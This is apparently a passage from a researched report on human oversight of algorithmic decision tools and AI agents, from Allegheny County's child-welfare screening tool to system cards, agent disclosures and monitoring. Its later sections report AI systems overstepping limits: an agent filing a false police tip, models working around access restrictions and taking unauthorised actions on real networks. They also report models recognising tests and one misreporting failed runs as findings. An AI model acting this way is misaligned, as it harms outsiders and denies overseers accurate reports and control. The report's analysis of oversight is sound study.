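The county prepared more openly than most. It asked the community for feedback and commissioned an independent ethics review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. It also published *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), a package of documents containing the ethics review, the county's response, the methods and two evaluations. The documentation served its purpose, because independent researchers used it, along with data from the county, to find faults in the tool.

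### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores because database queries had returned zeros where a family did have a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones. They studied 11,802 reports on which screeners had a choice, all from the first 17 months.

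The screeners noticed many of the errors. They investigated almost 60% of cases in which the software displayed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. Caseworkers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real need.

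The screeners were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they rejected mistaken instructions more often but still followed most of them. Most errors were small, so the study provides less evidence about how screeners would handle large ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well because they could hear the call and look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A score of 4 looks odd to someone who can see a long family history on another screen. People hired since 2016 have never done the work without a score, and might be more prone to automation bias. The study can't show whether they are, because its data end in 2017.

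### Did screeners reduce racial disparity?

A team at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. In 2022 the team reported a gap of 20 percentage points between black and white children for the tool alone and 9 points for screeners using it. The county then sent the team corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

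| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held, in that screeners kept the gap far below what the tool would have produced alone, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool was introduced. The simulated system would also have selected 58% of all children for investigation, many more than the screeners did. If it had selected only the mandatory cases, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

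Correcting the data also reversed the accuracy result, from the tool being 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners to being 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the comparison is unfair to the screeners because it scores them on predicting removals, which they were not trying to do.

The team's interviews suggest that screeners narrowed the gap by considering the allegation and the family's circumstances as a whole, and by making allowances for what they believed the score got wrong. The county had published long technical reports, but these didn't give screeners the explanation they needed, so they had to work out the tool's faults themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises interviews in which screeners said they had little information about the tool, considered it unreliable, and had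 turned guessing how it worked into a kind of game.

### The ACLU's critique and the county's evidence

*The Devil is in the Details*, by the ACLU and others, examines a version of the tool that the county was using in 2021 and argues that its designers made policy decisions under the guise of technical ones. For example, one child's score could make the whole household count as high risk, even if the report concerned another child. In a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, the report might concern the youngest, who scores 5, but the household would count as high risk if the eldest scored 18. Under this rule, 33% of black households in the data were high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Larger families don't explain the difference, because black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

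The ACLU also objected to using records that people can't change. Time in the county jail stays on a parent's record permanently, even without a conviction. About 27% of reports on black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% for other households. When the team retrained the model without the probation data, its area under the curve, the accuracy measure the designers had tried to maximise, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could therefore have dropped the probation data with almost no loss of accuracy.

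The county did not respond to two requests for comment before the ACLU published, but it has defended the tool elsewhere. Erin Dalton, who directs its human services department, said that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to the NCJA, a criminal justice association. The county's main evidence is a study it commissioned from Stanford University, summarised in its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). After the county introduced the tool and related policy changes, screeners investigated fewer low-risk children and more high-risk ones, and fewer children were removed from home.

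The Stanford researchers estimated that these changes closed 32% of the racial gap in investigations, although this result was not statistically significant. They also estimated that the changes closed 92% of the racial gap in opening a case after an investigation, which was significant. An independent team using a different method found that 46% of the gap in investigations had closed. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, the figure was 50%.

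These results look much better than the fall from 7.8 to 7.1 points, partly because the studies measure different things. The Stanford researchers compared the period before the tool with one that began in late 2019, and adjusted for each child's risk score. If screeners investigated every household with a score of 18, regardless of race, this comparison would find equal treatment at that score, even if black households reached 18 more often because of old probation records. The county's evidence suggests that screeners have become more consistent, which could be true even if the ACLU is right to dispute the scores themselves.

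Human oversight therefore worked better here than in many experiments, and documentation exposed errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The county did much less to give families a way to challenge a score. The safety of children conflicted with the right of families, especially black families, not to face suspicion because of old records or contact with public services.

The tool has changed since these studies. The county introduced a second version in December 2018 and was using a third by the time the ACLU published its critique. In October 2026 the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use.

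### Refusal, live testing and stopping

| | Amsterdam | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Could affected people refuse? | No. Their council objected and the city went ahead | No. The county consulted the community, but families can't opt out |
| Did the authority test the system live before full use? | Yes, first without consequences and then in a short pilot | It validated the model before launch and studied the effects afterwards |
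| Was stopping a real option? | Yes, and the city stopped | In principle, but the county has revised the tool instead |

Neither government gave affected people a veto, but Amsterdam did consult a standing body of benefit recipients, whose objections became public. A lawyer quoted by the Associated Press (2022) said that many families in Pennsylvania can't object because they have never heard of the tool.

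Live testing made the clearest difference. Allegheny County could have held a silent trial for a few months and compared the scores with ones recalculated from the full records. This would probably have revealed the faulty database queries before they affected any family. The county also decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It has had to estimate the tool's effects from before-and-after comparisons, which are harder to interpret because policies changed and a pandemic began.

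Ending the pilot in Amsterdam was easier than ending Allegheny County's tool would be, because the pilot was temporary, caseworkers could still do the job without it, and one politician had the authority to end it and would take the blame if he didn't. Allegheny County has built ten years of procedures and training around its tool. Its leaders also believe the tool protects children, and if they withdrew it and a child then died, people would ask why they had withdrawn it. Illinois, however, dropped its own predictive child-welfare tool, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes systems that courts stopped, such as a Dutch one for detecting welfare fraud.

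### How far do two cases generalise?

In Amsterdam, a model passed a bias test on past applications but failed on new ones. In Allegheny County, experienced staff caught some of a system's errors. These cases show that such results are possible, but not how likely they are in another city.

The cases are also unusual because both governments gave outsiders the data to criticise them. Authorities that hide their systems may run worse ones, or may have less to say about them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that evidence is still limited on how public-sector AI behaves once it is part of an organisation's work. Researchers therefore can't yet say whether Amsterdam's failure or Allegheny County's mixed record is typical.

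Small differences in procedure may also matter. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a tool similar to Allegheny's, workers saw the score only in team meetings, where a colleague could question it. Its results may not hold for a screener working alone. Both governments were also using AI to decide whom to investigate, where a wrong flag harms someone who did not ask to be assessed. A system that looks for people missing out on benefits could make as many mistakes and do much less harm.

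## Do these practices work for general-purpose models and agents?

Smart Check and the Allegheny tool each produced one kind of score for one office. A general-purpose language model has no fixed job. The same model might help a pupil with homework and draft a bank's credit memos, and its developer can't foresee every use. Selbst and colleagues warned against moving a tool from one social setting to another, but companies sell general-purpose models for use in many settings.

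Other organisations also adapt these models. Suppose a city's housing office hires a software firm to build an assistant for applicants on top of a commercial model. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, the firm knows which instructions and tools it added, and the office knows its applicants, but nobody knows all three. A fault in the underlying model can also affect many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

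An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. This makes mistakes harder to contain. A chatbot that misstates the housing rules does harm if an applicant believes it, but an agent could mistakenly take the applicant off the waiting list.

### What a system card tells outsiders

A model card can report results for a model's intended use. A general-purpose model has too many uses for that, so developers organise system cards by type of risk and behaviour. For example, OpenAI's summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers how the model handles harmful requests, responds to deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and treats users under 18. The card also has a section on alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers and users intend. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded this section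 to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The housing office could learn from such a card whether the model tends to exceed its instructions, but not whether the assistant would treat applicants with poor English fairly, because that depends on the firm's instructions and the office's records.

Outsiders can check only some of a card's claims. Anyone can send harmful requests to the public product and see how it responds. But developers run some of their most important tests on a model without the safeguards that customers get, and outsiders can't normally repeat those tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that outsiders also can't tell whether the developer trained the model on similar tests.

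Anthropic also publishes a longer argument about danger every three to six months. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and then lists its own limitations. It includes some unflattering material, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

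In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read an internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

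The review was fairly light because it relied only on the document Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR then got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

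Outside reviewers can still catch errors that an ordinary reader would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey about how well a model could do research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

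### What agent developers disclose

A system card for a model doesn't necessarily cover the products that other companies build on it. Staufer and colleagues therefore recorded 45 facts about each of the 30 agents they studied, using public information up to the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Judging from the figures, only about 8% of the entries on all other subjects were blank.

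The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that, of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also make the underlying models. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer calls the contrast between what developers publish about capability and what they publish about safety "a weaker form of safety washing".

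A blank entry doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves, and they left out tests of the underlying models. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Whether or not a developer ran tests, the housing office can't rely on tests that nobody will show it.

### Data and participation

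The researchers who studied the health-cost algorithm could repair it by changing what it predicted. The housing office can't do the same, because it doesn't train the model and the model has no single target to correct. The office can still choose which of its own records the assistant uses. But as it works, an agent also reads web pages and emails, which no datasheet describes.

Participation produces less specific guidance when nobody knows how people will use a system. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, members of the public could agree on general principles for a chatbot, but not on how it should treat a family with no fixed address. Homeless people and caseworkers could help settle that question at the housing office, where somebody can still change the assistant's instructions and permissions.

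Agents also affect people who never chose to use them, such as a landlord who receives an agent's email. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents don't tell users or third parties by default that they are AI, so the landlord may not know there is a system to object to.

### When a model recognises a test

A test supports a prediction about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A loan model cannot distinguish a test file from a real application, but a language model often can, because it processes the whole scenario as text and some scenarios look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I think you're testing me," and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

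Newer models also show evaluation awareness. The safety lab Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of it.

An overall recognition rate of 41% could hide a much higher rate in high-stakes scenarios. Suppose testers write 900 routine scenarios and 100 high-stakes ones. The model recognises 35% of the routine scenarios as tests and 96% of the high-stakes ones, perhaps because dramatic situations look more contrived. The overall rate is then 41.1%, but only four high-stakes scenarios go unrecognised. If the model would behave badly in 10% of real high-stakes situations, there is about a 66% chance that it would pass all four (0.9⁴). If it also behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the testers will probably report a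 perfect score on the high-stakes scenarios.

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. The published recognition rates are also uncertain, because researchers usually infer recognition from what a model writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can compare behaviour in scenarios the model recognises as tests with behaviour in those it doesn't, but the scenarios probably differ in other ways too.

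Good results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is real progress on the test. But even if a model did not recognise the test, 300 trials without a failure could not rule out a true failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such tasks. If a model does recognise the test, more trials of the same kind won't help much.

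### Benchmark scores and real work

A more ordinary weakness of ability tests is that their questions may not resemble the job. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. It graded the output against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported in November 2026 that none of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

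The two strongest models were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results but 17 points apart on its real tasks. The model that did worse on those tasks scored higher on GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The scores in the last row are from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
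| Epoch's index of benchmark results | About equal | About equal |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx: 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance | 16.4% | 19.3% |

Both rankings may be right, since the tasks are different. GDPx also counts a biology or cybersecurity task as failed when a model's safety filter blocks it, which Kan and colleagues admit is arguably unfair as a measure of intelligence. The housing office can't use either ranking to choose a model for letters to applicants, so it would have to try both models on its own letters.

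Work that earns a partial score can also contain mistakes that are hard to spot. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the final report could easily have believed that finding.

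AI is still worth considering for work, despite Epoch's results. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. As with Epic's sepsis model and the chatbots in the Oxford medical study, a benchmark score was a poor substitute for testing the system where people would use it.

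### Approving and interrupting agents

A welfare official can at least see each decision before it takes effect, but an agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task. If the housing agent takes 200 actions in an hour and asks permission for each, a caseworker gets a request every 18 seconds and will probably start approving them without reading them.

Many products therefore give people a different role. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of agent autonomy on which the user's role moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They place browser agents on the last two levels, where users have little opportunity to step in during a task. Business agents often start near the bottom of the scale while someone is designing them and move to the upper levels once they are running.

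*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent were more likely than new users to let it act without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They may have become complacent about individual approvals, or they may have learned where their attention was most useful. These explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing which mistakes the users missed.

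Interrupting an agent also works better in jobs where its mistakes can be undone. A programmer can usually reverse a bad edit, but a caseworker who notices a wrong eviction notice a minute after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had the department's tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

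Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Nobody had translated the general term "destructive" into a requirement that software could enforce. A ban on submitting any form would have been crude, but a program could have enforced it before the tip went out.

Nobody noticed the agent's tip to the police for 72 days, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The notification went to the police department's spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They never passed the tip on to detectives, so it did little damage, but this was due to a spam filter rather than any oversight of the agent.

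Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October with several other cases, some of which involved websites run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic described the known impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

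Other tests had already caused more serious incidents. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with safety filters off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, an evaluation partner's software told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Testers therefore have to choose between live access, which can harm outsiders, and a sealed environment, which may be less realistic and easier for a model to recognise.

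Finding such incidents afterwards takes a great deal of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed an incident from January. Staff found the relevant transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the software flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do the review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

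Using AI to check AI is probably unavoidable at this scale, but the checker may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. In Epoch's November study, models preferred their own output to human work that was better. Outside scrutiny helped in the January case even before METR read the transcripts, because Anthropic had to collect them.

### Better institutions or better alignment?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

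If they are right, the socio-technical view becomes more important as models improve. A housing agent that followed its instructions perfectly would still do harm, and faster than caseworkers could, if the city told it to treat the results of a bad questionnaire as the final decision. However much alignment improved, the city would still have to decide which families should come first.

Others doubt that practices designed for narrow decision tools can provide assurance about highly capable agents. An auditor can compare a hiring tool's selections by race because those selections are visible. An agent that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would pass such an audit. Regulators could demand proof of safety, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She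 adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. METR's October review supports this concern. If the risk is low mainly because models can't do enough damage, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

The summer's incidents provide evidence for both sides, since a correct configuration would have kept Claude off the internet and better alignment would have reduced the harm it did there. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter it later retracted that Claude had broken into outside systems because of the configuration error, not misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful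 actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The two positions are compatible on much of what to do next. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that independent scientists can judge it and the industry can develop shared standards. She also wants those standards enforced uniformly, including across borders. These institutional remedies need technical research to give inspectors something worth measuring.

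They differ more over how much time there is. If organisations adopt AI slowly, regulators can learn from small failures like the false tip before larger ones occur. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance too quickly for tests and inspectors to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kapoor and colleagues also take the prospect of much faster AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

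How much an organisation has to rely on alignment also depends on what it lets an agent do. The housing office could let its assistant draft letters but not send them or change the waiting list. A caseworker checking the letters would still miss some errors, but the office wouldn't need to know how the model behaves unsupervised. An AI company whose agents write its code and run its experiments can't restrict them so tightly without giving up most of their value, so it has a much greater need for technical methods that don't yet exist.
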